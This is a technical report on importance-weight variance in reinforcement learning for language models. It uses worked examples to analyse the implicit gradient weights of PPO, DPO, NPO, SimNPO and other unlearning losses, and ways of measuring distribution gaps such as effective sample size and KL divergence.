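# Importance-weight variance control applied to unlearning and preference-optimization losses

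## Background: training on text the current model did not write

Importance weighting estimates an average under one probability distribution using samples from another. It weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the distribution of interest to its probability under the distribution that produced it. Reinforcement learning uses it to train a model on another model's output. A long-standing problem there is that a few very large weights can outweigh the rest of the data, so practitioners cap the weights, drop samples or rescale the total.

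Preference optimization and unlearning also train language models on text that the current model did not write. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses that people have ranked, and unlearning uses text that the model should forget. Their loss functions also multiply each response's contribution by a number, though it is often not presented as a weight. Both methods have a well-known failure: preference optimization can make the preferred responses less probable than before, and unlearning can damage unrelated abilities. Reinforcement learning theory describes the effects of badly chosen weights in terms of bias and variance. This report examines how much of these two failures that theory predicts.

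### The policy gradient

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. It works token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, and generating a response means drawing a sample from this distribution. Suppose some rule gives every response a reward R(y). Training then aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all responses. There are far too many responses to compute that sum. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, nevertheless has a convenient form, because the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y):

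gradient of expected reward = average, over responses drawn from π, of R(y) ∇ log π(y)

A training program can sample a few responses, multiply the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, and take the mean. Updating the model with this gradient makes responses with positive reward more likely and responses with negative reward less likely. This is REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) starts its account of off-policy training from it. The number that multiplies ∇ log π(y) is the gradient weight. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning in the same form, as a source of text plus a coefficient on the gradient of its log-probability, so that their different-looking losses can be compared.

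The formula holds only when the responses come from π itself, which makes the training on-policy. If they come from another distribution μ, called the behaviour policy, the training is off-policy. This happens when teams reuse old responses to save computing time, or generate responses on separate machines whose copy of the model is some updates behind. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, study a less obvious source. Current systems generate responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) treats some mismatch of this kind as inevitable. The gap between μ and π can be much wider for preference data and forget sets, whose text may come from people or another model. The probability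 that the source gave to each response is often unknown.

### The importance ratio

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The behaviour policy writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current model would write A 40% of the time and B 60%. A earns a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, so the current model's expected reward is 0.6, but the average reward in the behaviour policy's data is 0.2.

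Weighting each sample by the importance ratio, π(y)/μ(y), corrects this. The ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for B, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 × 1 = 0.6, the correct value. The ratio also corrects the gradient. If the model has a single parameter, the log-odds of B, then ∇ log π(B) is 0.4 and the true policy gradient is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Unweighted data give 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, a third of the correct size, and multiplying by B's ratio of 3 gives 0.24.

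Owen (2018) gives a one-line general proof in *Monte Carlo*. Averaging over samples from μ multiplies each term by μ(y), and the ratio π(y)/μ(y) cancels that factor, leaving the average under π. This requires μ to give some probability to every response that matters under π, because weighting cannot recover a response that never appears in the data.

### Bias and variance

An estimator is a rule for estimating an unknown quantity from data. Its bias is the difference between its average result, over many hypothetical repetitions with fresh data, and the true value. Its variance measures how widely the results spread around their average. Its mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n but does not change the bias.

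In the example, the exact ratio has no bias, but each weighted sample is either 0 or 3, with a variance of 1.44. Samples from the current model would have a variance of 0.24, a sixth of that. The table compares the exact ratio with using no weight and with truncation, which here replaces any ratio above 2 with 2.

| Weight | Bias | Variance per sample | Squared error, 10 samples | Squared error, 100 samples |
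| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.176 | 0.162 |
| Ratio truncated at 2 | −0.2 | 0.64 | 0.104 | 0.046 |
| Exact ratio | 0 | 1.44 | 0.144 | 0.014 |

With ten samples, the truncated ratio is the most accurate of the three, even though it is biased. The truncated and exact ratios are equally accurate at twenty samples, and the exact ratio is more accurate beyond that. So the best weight depends on the amount of data as well as on the two distributions.

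Correcting bias usually raises variance. The responses that most need extra weight are those that the current model favours but the behaviour policy seldom wrote, so the data contain few of them. A full correction has to weight each one heavily to make up for the many that are missing, and the estimate then varies with whether a batch happens to include one. Shrinking the large weights reduces this variance but removes the part of the correction that corrected the most bias. Owen shows that importance sampling can instead give lower variance than direct sampling if the sampling distribution is chosen well, but that distribution is already fixed when the training text already exists.

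Owen warns that unbounded importance weights can make an estimate's variance infinite even where direct sampling would give a finite variance, and describes a simulation of a project schedule in which a single observation out of 10,000 carried 43% of the total weight. The problem is severe for language models because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If the current model assigns each of 100 tokens a probability just 10% higher than the behaviour policy did, the ratio is 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 13,800. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calls plain importance sampling infeasible in practice for this reason. Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids the product, but it corrects only the choice of the next token given the preceding ones. Those preceding tokens still follow the behaviour policy's distribution, so even exact token ratios leave some bias.

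Single tokens can also cause problems. Yu and colleagues measured the disagreement between the two pieces of software on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of the network's parts. Their upper bound on the error of an exactly corrected gradient was more than twenty times as large as the matching variance bound for an uncorrected one, because of a few extreme tokens. Truncation replaces the term that can become very large with a constant but adds a squared-bias term, which is the tradeoff in the table above. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) lists other remedies in use, including deleting tokens with extreme ratios and discarding whole responses, and criticizes each for moving the method further from policy-gradient theory.

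### Three kinds of training

In reinforcement learning for language models, the behaviour policy is usually a slightly older copy of the model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples a batch of responses and then makes several updates on it, only the first of which is on-policy. PPO multiplies each token's importance ratio by an advantage, an estimate of how much better that token turned out than expected. It also clips the ratio. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token with positive advantage stops contributing gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. A token still contributes gradient if its ratio has moved the wrong way, down for a positive advantage or up for a negative one. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on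 seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, and it averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the same objective averaged −0.39, largely because it did far worse than random on one task.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath*, keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but estimates the advantage differently. It samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO therefore doesn't need PPO's value function, a separate network that predicts rewards; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts two sets of model weights in memory instead of three. The original GRPO run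 made a single update per batch of fresh responses, so its ratios were 1 and clipping, which starts to matter when a batch is reused, had no effect.

Preference optimization dispenses with fresh samples. The data are triples of a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the standard goal of maximizing reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a reference model, the frozen copy of the model from before training. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form, and solving it backwards expresses the reward as β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then assumed that the probability of people preferring one response to another is a logistic function σ of the difference in rewards. The prompt term cancels in the difference, which leaves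 the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

The ratios here resemble importance ratios, except that they divide by the reference model's probability instead of the behaviour policy's. The two probabilities are the same if the reference model wrote the responses, as in the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues. For public datasets that the reference model did not write, they recommended first fitting it to the preferred responses to bring it closer to the behaviour policy. The loss contains no term for who wrote the text.

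Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, the text whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, on which behaviour should stay the same. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had trained on the retain set alone, but retraining from scratch usually takes too much compute. The simplest substitute is gradient ascent, which raises the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. This amounts to minimizing the average of log π(y) over the forget set, with the same gradient weight for every response. But log π(y) has no lower bound, and halving a probability of one in a billion lowers this objective exactly as much as halving a probability of one in two. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that, for a simple classifier, the gradient stays roughly the same size after the model has forgotten an example,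 so the parameters keep drifting at a steady rate. Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), reduces the weight as forgetting proceeds. Many unlearning methods also add a term that rewards good predictions on the retain set.

### Two failures

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of preferred responses during training meant to favour them. The DPO loss permits it because the loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected terms. If β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 10, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the preferred response has become about seven times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Unintentional Unalignment* and demonstrated it by using DPO on a single prompt to train small models of the time to answer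 "No" rather than "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Razin and colleagues class displacement as benign if the lost probability goes to another phrasing of the same answer.

Capability loss is a fall in performance on tasks that the training was not meant to change. Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed it when they trained models to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Under gradient ascent, the model's score on everything else quickly dropped to zero. Fluency also suffered. When asked for the name of a forgotten geology author, a model that had also trained on the retain set just repeated the fragment "narr", whereas a model that had unlearned successfully would have given a wrong name fluently.

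### Three jobs for a weight

A weight on a response can correct for sampling from the wrong distribution, limit variance, or stop updates from growing without bound. Discussions of importance weighting often conflate these functions, partly because the exact ratio performs two of them.

Suppose the rewards in the two-response example change so that A earns −1 and B earns 0. A is now a negative example, a response whose probability should fall, and it still makes up 80% of the data. Without a weight, the average push on the log-odds of B is 0.8 × π(B). This push is 0.48 at the start, rises to 0.79 once A's probability has dropped to 1%, and never fades however rare A becomes. With the exact ratio, the push is π(A) × π(B), which starts at 0.24 and has shrunk to 0.01 by the same point. The ratio gives the correct policy gradient, and it also weakens the push as A becomes rare.

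It does not reduce variance, though, and other weights make different trade-offs. Le Roux and colleagues classified several rules by their variance and whether their objective is bounded. Unweighted REINFORCE on fixed data has low variance but an unbounded objective. The exact ratio bounds the objective but has high variance. Truncating the ratio at 1 lowers the variance and keeps the objective bounded, since the cap changes only large ratios and the bound depends on small ones. However, the truncated ratio no longer fully corrects for the sampling distribution.

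Preference optimization and unlearning may not need the importance-ratio correction, because whether an estimate is biased depends on its target. In reinforcement learning, the target is expected reward under the current model, and the ratio corrects for samples that model did not write. Gradient ascent uses an average over the forget set, which a batch drawn uniformly from that set estimates without bias and without a ratio. The same is true of DPO and its preference pairs. These losses are off-policy but still unbiased for the objectives they minimize, so omitting the correction is an error only if they are meant to do what a policy gradient does. The need to limit the effect of negative examples does not depend on the target, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds such examples in all three families. Whether each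 loss needs a weight to correct bias or to limit negative examples therefore has to be tested at each later step of choosing the weight, from measuring the gap between the distributions to checking the finished model.

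## Finding the weight each loss already applies

Papers on unlearning and preference optimization usually print a loss rather than a weight, but one step of calculus recovers the weight. These losses depend on the model's parameters only through the log-probabilities of the training responses. If s stands for log π(y), the chain rule gives

∇L = (dL/ds) ∇s = (dL/ds) ∇ log π(y)

The gradient weight is the derivative of the loss with respect to the response's log-probability. Automatic-differentiation software can compute it directly. Minimizing the loss makes the response less likely if the derivative is positive and more likely if it is negative.

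It helps to treat the size of the weight separately from its sign. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He et al., 2026) shows that several methods for reweighting supervised fine-tuning multiply each token's log-probability by a coefficient that is never negative, so it can weaken or strengthen the push towards a training token but cannot reverse it. In the three families of methods here, the sign is also set separately, by membership of the forget set, the preference label or the sign of the advantage.

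Multiplying log π(y) by the weight, and treating the weight as a constant during differentiation, gives a simpler loss with the same gradient as the original. *Understanding Negative Learning* (Wang et al.) uses such "gradient-equivalent" forms to analyse NPO and DPO. The two losses have different values, so their curves are not comparable.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

For gradient ascent the loss on one response is s itself. Its derivative is 1, whatever the model's current probability for the response.

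Zhang and colleagues obtained NPO by deleting the preferred response from the DPO loss, since a forget set contains only text to avoid. With r for the ratio of the current model's probability to the reference model's, the loss on one response is

L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The reference model never changes, so increasing s by a small amount increases log r by the same amount, and the derivative of r^β with respect to s is βr^β. The chain rule then gives

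dL/ds = (2/β) × βr^β / (1 + r^β) = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Training starts at the reference model, where r and the weight are both 1. The weight falls towards 0 as r does, and it stays below 2 however large r becomes. The constant β sets how quickly the weight changes with r. As β approaches 0, r^β approaches 1 for every r, so the weight approaches 1 everywhere and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

When r is small, the weight is close to 2r^β. With β = 0.1, that is twice the tenth root of the ratio, which falls far more slowly than the ratio. At r = e⁻¹⁰ the plain ratio is about 0.00005, but the NPO weight is about 0.54. At r = e⁻⁵⁰ the ratio is about 2 × 10⁻²², and the NPO weight is about 0.013. In a response of 100 tokens, r = e⁻¹⁰ means that the average token has become about 10% less likely, and r = e⁻⁵⁰ means about 39% less likely. After the 10% drop, an exact importance weight would make the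 response's contribution to the gradient negligible, while the NPO weight is still over half its value at r = 1.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes NPO's gradient as vanishing for large negative log-ratios. This is correct in the limit, but β determines how quickly the weight approaches zero as r falls. The weight reaches 0.013 at r = e⁻¹⁰ with β = 0.5, but only at r = e⁻⁵⁰ with β = 0.1. With β = 1, the weight is nearly 2r for small r, so it shrinks in proportion to the ratio.

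In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the average weight does fall in practice, dropping rapidly from 1 to 0 as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors. The responses that kept larger weights tended to have gradients that did little harm to other data, but these responses often contributed little to forgetting. Some responses with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 did considerable harm.

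### Removing the reference model

Every NPO weight starts at 1, so NPO initially weights all examples equally. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) found that most weights were still near 1 during the first epoch on TOFU, so NPO behaved much like gradient ascent in that epoch.

Fan and colleagues also object to the weights NPO applies later in unlearning. Suppose two forget responses of equal length now both have a log-probability of −30, but one started at −10 and the other at −25. With β = 0.1, NPO gives the first a weight of 0.24 and the second 0.76, although they are now equally probable. Fan and colleagues argue that strongly memorized text, which starts out more probable, therefore gets too little weight. This is true when current probabilities are equal, but both responses started with a weight of 1, and the memorized one now has the lower weight only because its probability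 has fallen further.

Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces log r in the NPO loss with the average log-probability per token. With |y| for the number of tokens, g for the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and an optional margin set to zero as they usually do, the weight is

(1/|y|) × 2g^β / (1 + g^β)

This has the same form as NPO's weight, with g in place of r and a division by length. The two responses in the example would now get equal weights. Since g is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the weight cannot exceed 1/|y|. *CALIBURN* (2026) describes the change as replacing the reference model's probability in NPO with a dummy value of 1. Setting that probability to 0 would not have worked, because r^β would cancel and leave a constant weight, which is gradient ascent again. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that SimNPO's weight depends only on the probability the current model assigns to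 the text, so it does not account for where the model started.

### DPO

The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where the margin m is β log r⁺ − β log r⁻. Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the ratios of the current model's probability to the reference model's for the preferred and the rejected response. The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −σ(−m). Raising the preferred log-probability by a small amount raises m by β times that amount, and raising the rejected one lowers m by the same amount. Therefore

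∇L = −β σ(−m) [ ∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻) ]

Both responses have a weight of βσ(−m), with opposite signs. At the start of training m is 0 and the weight is β/2, or 0.05 if β is 0.1. The weight shrinks towards 0 as the model comes to favour the preferred response more than the reference model did, and rises towards β if it comes to favour that response less.

Written in terms of the two ratios, the sigmoid is

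σ(−m) = (r⁻)^β / [ (r⁺)^β + (r⁻)^β ]

If r⁺ stays at 1, this becomes r^β / (1 + r^β) for the rejected response, which is NPO's weight apart from a constant factor. NPO is thus a DPO update on the rejected response alone that treats the preferred response's probability as unchanged.

Rafailov and colleagues call the sigmoid factor a "dynamic, per-example importance weight". Without it, every pair gets the same weight however well the model already orders it, and they found that the model could then degenerate. Their experiment shows that the factor matters for stability, but not that it corrects for where the responses came from, as an importance ratio does.

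### Weights on single tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its token log-probabilities, so a weight on a response applies equally to all its tokens. *CALIBURN* criticizes NPO and SimNPO for this. If unlearning has already made one name in an answer very unlikely, the NPO weight falls for the rest of the answer too.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues derived a token weight by rewriting gradient ascent. Since ∇ log p equals ∇p/p, the gradient for a token of probability p is 1/p times the gradient of the probability. They attribute excessive unlearning to this factor, which is 2 at a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 at 0.001. The same gradient has a constant weight of 1 when written in terms of ∇ log p. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also works with gradients of the probability, so its coefficients must be multiplied by the probability before they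 are compared with weights on ∇ log π.

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies each token's log-probability by p^β, where p is the token's probability. An exponent of 1 cancels the factor 1/p in the gradient of the log-probability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the method, used exponents of 5 and 7, which reduce the weight much faster as p falls. With an exponent of 5, the weight is 0.59 at a probability of 0.9, 0.03 at 0.5 and 0.00001 at 0.1.

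The code has to treat this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. If it differentiates p^β log p as a whole, the weight becomes p^β(1 + β log p), which is negative for every token with a probability below e^(−1/β). With β = 5, that threshold is 0.82, so the unlearning loss would train the model to produce every token below it. Computing the derivative numerically for one unlikely token would reveal the mistake.

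They also applied the NPO formula separately to each token, using the ratio of the token's current probability to its reference-model probability. The best exponents were 4 and 5, compared with 0.5 for ordinary NPO. The token weights can still decline more slowly, because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 100 tokens has fallen to 90% of its original probability, ordinary NPO with β = 0.5 gives the response a weight of about 0.01, while the token version with β = 4 gives each token a weight of about 0.79. An exponent tuned for whole responses therefore can't be used to choose one for tokens.

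*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates two reasons for weighting tokens unequally, saturation and importance. Saturation weighting concentrates on tokens the model has not yet forgotten. Each token gets a weight of p/(p + τ), where p is the probability the model gives it and τ is 1 by default, so the weight is 0.5 at a probability of 100% and about 0.01 at 1%. Importance weighting concentrates on tokens that carry the meaning of an answer. The team labelled the tokens of TOFU answers by hand, with four people reviewing each example, and gave important tokens a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3. These importance weights stay fixed during training and, despite the name, are unrelated to importance ratios.

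Labeling tokens by hand is too laborious for general use, so Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute. They found that most important tokens were unlikely, which suggested (1 − p)^β as a simplified importance weight. Their simplified saturation weight is p^β, the same as WGA. As a token becomes less likely, the saturation weight falls toward 0 while the simplified importance weight rises toward 1, so the importance weight does not prevent the loss from pushing on tokens that are already unlikely.

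SatImp, the paper's final method, multiplies the two simplified weights. With the published exponents, the product is p⁵(1 − p), which peaks at a probability of 0.83 and never exceeds 0.07. Gradient ascent has a weight of 1 throughout, so SatImp is at least 14 times weaker than gradient ascent relative to a retain term of the same strength. Comparisons between weights have to account for this difference in scale as well as the difference in shape.

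The push on a token depends on ∇ log p as well as the weight. Language models compute a raw score for each possible token, called a logit, and then convert these scores to probabilities. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) derives the gradient on these logits in supervised fine-tuning, and its size for the training token's own logit is 1 − p. Under gradient ascent, a token with probability 0.99 therefore gets a push of 0.01 on its own logit, and one with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. With a constant weight, the push grows as the token becomes less likely, but levels off at 1. With WGA, the push is p^β(1 − p), which falls back to 0 as p approaches 0.

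### PPO and truncated importance sampling

For a token with importance ratio r and advantage A, the unclipped PPO loss is −rA. The derivative of r with respect to the token's log-probability is r itself, so the weight has size r|A|. Once the clip takes effect, a constant replaces r in the loss, so the token's weight is 0.

The clip in "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (Schulman et al.) puts an upper limit on a token's weight only when its advantage is positive. With the usual clip setting of 0.2, that limit is 1.2 times the advantage. A token with negative advantage and a ratio of 5 gets a weight of five times its advantage.

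Truncated importance sampling instead multiplies A ∇ log π(y) by min(r, c), where c is the cap. A sample whose ratio exceeds the cap still contributes, with weight c|A|, because the software treats the capped ratio as a constant when it computes the gradient. If min(r, c) replaces r inside the loss, its derivative above the cap is 0, and the method silently drops the sample instead of truncating its weight. In papers and code libraries, "clip" can mean either arrangement.

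*Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight of this kind for unlearning. It builds on a method that rewards a model for refusing questions about the forget set and for answering neighbouring questions normally. Its addition, ReRULE, stores groups of responses that earned low rewards early in training and reuses them later. By then the model has changed, so ReRULE weights each stored response by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the older model that wrote it. This is a true importance ratio because its denominator is the response's probability under the behaviour policy, which Pang and colleagues can compute because they generated the responses themselves. ReRULE limits the ratio to a set range, normalizes it and multiplies it by the advantage and ∇ log π(y).

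### The weights compared

In the table, r is a ratio and p is a probability. For DPO, the relevant ratio is r⁻/r⁺ because the weight depends on both responses' ratios. The weights for PPO and importance sampling are multiples of the size of the advantage.

| Loss | Weight depends on | Near 0 | At 1 | Very large | Applies per | Positive and negative examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
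| Gradient ascent | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | Response or token (identical) | Negative only |
| NPO | r to reference model | Falls slowly to 0 | 1 | 2 | Response | Negative only |
| DPO | r⁻/r⁺ | 0 | β/2 | β | Pair | Same size, opposite signs |
| SimNPO | Mean token probability g | 0 | 1/length | Impossible | Response | Negative only |
| WGA | p | 0 | 1 | Impossible | Token | Negative only |
| Saturation (τ = 1) | p | 0 | 0.5 | Impossible | Token | Negative only |
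| Importance | Hand label | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.7 or 0.3 | Impossible | Token | Negative only |
| PPO | r to behaviour policy | 0 | 1 | Positive: 0. Negative: no limit | Token | Different |
| Truncated importance sampling | r to behaviour policy | 0 | 1 | Cap c | Token or response | Alike |

PPO's weight on negative tokens is the only one in the table that can grow without limit. The weights of NPO and DPO can at most double from their starting values, so no single response can dominate the others through a very large weight, as a few samples do in ordinary importance sampling. Extreme weights, the most familiar source of importance-weight variance, therefore cannot explain likelihood displacement or capability loss under these two losses.

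Bounded weights can still be unequal. Suppose a batch holds 32 forget responses, and NPO has pushed 31 of them down to r = e⁻⁵⁰ while one remains at r = 1. That one response has about 70% of the total weight because the other weights have shrunk. The gradient ∇ log π(y) can also be large for a long response, even when its weight is bounded, because it sums the gradients of all the response's tokens.

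### Where the analogy with importance weights fails

NPO and DPO divide by the reference model's probability, but the reference model often did not generate the data. Suppose another model generated a response with probability e⁻⁵⁰, and the reference model gives it probability e⁻⁸⁰. When training begins, the current model is identical to the reference model, so the true importance ratio is e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. An importance-weighted policy gradient would therefore give the response almost no weight. NPO gives it a weight of 1 and DPO gives its pair β/2, exactly as they would if the reference model had generated it. These weights measure only how far the model has moved since training began, so they don't reflect how far the text was from the model at the start.

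*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reaches the same division in a different way. In its table of training methods, PPO's denominator is the older model that produced the samples, while DPO's is the current model. DPO's ratio therefore compares the current model with itself and is always 1. All of DPO's weight then appears where PPO has its advantage, and it measures how much the model can still learn from the preference pair.

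Fitting the reference model to the preferred responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended, only partly closes the gap, because the model may still poorly match whatever process produced the rejected ones. Even if the reference model had generated all the data, NPO's weight would not equal the importance ratio. At β = 0.1 and r = e⁻¹⁰, the weight is about 12,000 times too large. It stays roughly proportional to the ratio only when β is near 1 and r is small.

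WGA with an exponent of 1 more closely resembles an importance weight, since p is the ratio for a source that gives that token probability 1. But Li and colleagues caution that treating individual tokens as on-policy does not make the sequence on-policy, since the preceding tokens still come from the training text.

DPO also differs from importance weighting because its weight depends on the margin between the two responses in a pair. If training has made both responses e⁵⁰ times less likely, the margin is 0 and the weight is β/2, the same as on the first step. With β = 0.1, NPO's weight for the same rejected response would have fallen to about 1% of its starting value. If the preferred response has instead become e⁶⁰ times less likely, the margin at this β is −1 and DPO's weight is 0.073, almost 50% higher than at the start, so the loss pushes harder against a rejected response that the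 model would practically never write.

DPO's weight can also fall when the rejected response is as likely as it was at the start. If only the preferred response has changed, becoming e⁵⁰ times more likely, the weight falls to about 1% of its starting value. An importance ratio for the rejected response would change only if that response's own probability changed.

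## Measuring how far the training text is from the current model

When the behaviour policy's probabilities are available, the spread of the importance ratios π(y)/μ(y) shows how far the behaviour policy μ is from the current model π. If the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1. As they separate, most ratios fall towards 0 and a few become large. The average ratio over samples from μ can't measure this distance because it is 1 for any pair of distributions: weighting each ratio by μ(y) leaves π(y), which sums to 1.

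### The second moment and the effective sample size

The second moment of the ratios is the average of their squares. Since the ratios average 1, their variance is the second moment minus 1. This variance equals the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

average over μ of (π(y)/μ(y))² = 1 + χ²(π‖μ)

In the earlier two-response example, the ratio was 0.5 for 80% of samples and 3 for the other 20%. The second moment is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, so the chi-squared divergence is 1.

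The effective sample size converts this spread into a number of samples. For n ratios w₁ … wₙ it is

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The ESS equals n if all the ratios are equal and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. In large samples, ESS/n approaches 1/(1 + χ²), so 100 responses in the example have an ESS of about 50. *Stable Asynchrony* approximates the variance of a weighted gradient as the variance of one sample's gradient divided by the ESS. This assumes that the estimate is a sum divided by the total weight, and that the gradients are only weakly related to the weights. Neither condition held in the earlier table, where the exact ratio had six times the on-policy variance instead of the two times given by the approximation.

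The ESS falls quickly as responses get longer. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the log-ratios of single tokens are independent with variance σ², the log-ratio of t tokens has variance tσ². Suppose a response has 500 tokens and each log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. The variance for the whole response is then 500 × 0.01 = 5.

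Suppose also that the response's log-ratio follows a normal distribution, so the ratio is lognormal. Because the ratios must average 1, the mean log-ratio must be −2.5, and the second moment is e⁵, or about 148. The ESS is 1/148 of the sample, or about 0.7%, so 1,000 responses count as about 7. The median response has a ratio of 0.08. On average, half the total weight comes from the 1.3% of responses with ratios above 12.

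The lognormal model can overestimate the ESS. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested it on token ratios while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on responses from an increasingly outdated copy. The lognormal model predicted that the ESS would fall below half the sample at step 14, but the ESS did so at step 11 because a few tokens had larger ratios than expected under a normal distribution of log-ratios.

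### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, instead measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖μ), which is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the current model. They proved that importance sampling needs about exp(KL) samples, and that this many is enough, provided the log-ratio is usually close to its average under the current model. With far fewer samples, even the estimate of the constant 1, which is the mean of the ratios, usually comes out well below 1.

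To adapt one of their examples to text, suppose a response has 100 tokens with two options for each, and the behaviour policy picks the first option 50% of the time and the current model 70%. Then exp(KL) is about 3,700 and the second moment is about 2.8 million. The theorem gives only a rough order of magnitude here, because the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 under the current model, or a factor of about 50 in either direction.

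The two answers differ because squaring gives great influence to rare, very large ratios. An estimate can be accurate in nearly every batch and still have an enormous variance because of one batch in a million. For lognormal ratios, the second moment is exactly the square of exp(KL):

| Tokens | Standard deviation per token | exp(KL) | Second moment | 1,000 responses count as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
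| 500 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 819 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 368 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 12 | 148 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 485 million | Less than 1 |

Both measures are close to 1 when training is nearly on-policy, so the choice between them matters little in that case. They differ most when the ratios have a heavy upper tail. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives an example with two normal distributions that have the same mean, where the chi-squared divergence is infinite but the KL divergence is finite if the target's variance is at least twice that of the sampling distribution. For such cases, Sanz-Alonso proposes an alternative ESS based on KL, which is n divided by the exponential of the sum of ŵ log(nŵ), where each ŵ is a ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. Under the lognormal model, this ESS would be about 82 instead of 7 for the 1,000 responses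 of 500 tokens.

KL better indicates whether a typical batch gives an accurate estimate, while the second moment better indicates the average squared error. The second moment seems more relevant to training because a run takes many steps. It will probably include some rare bad batches, and each one changes the model that later steps start from. *Stable Asynchrony* describes a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using responses ten updates old. In that run, the ESS collapsed before the KL divergence jumped and the reward fell.

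Neither version of the ESS can detect responses that are missing from the sample. In an example adapted from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the behaviour policy writes a million different responses equally often, while the current model puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. A batch of 1,000 almost always misses that one response. Every ratio in the batch is then 0.5 and the ESS is 1,000, its maximum, even though the batch lacks a response the current model would write half the time. The problem does show up in the mean ratio, which is 0.5 instead of 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend monitoring the largest ratio's share of the total, with a threshold such as 1%, but acknowledge that this check also fails in their example.

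### Token ratios and response ratios

If the loss weights each token by its own ratio instead of the response ratio, the second moment in the 500-token example is only 1.01, but some bias remains. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that this gives the gradient of a different objective, in which the current model samples one token at a time and the behaviour policy samples everything before and after it.

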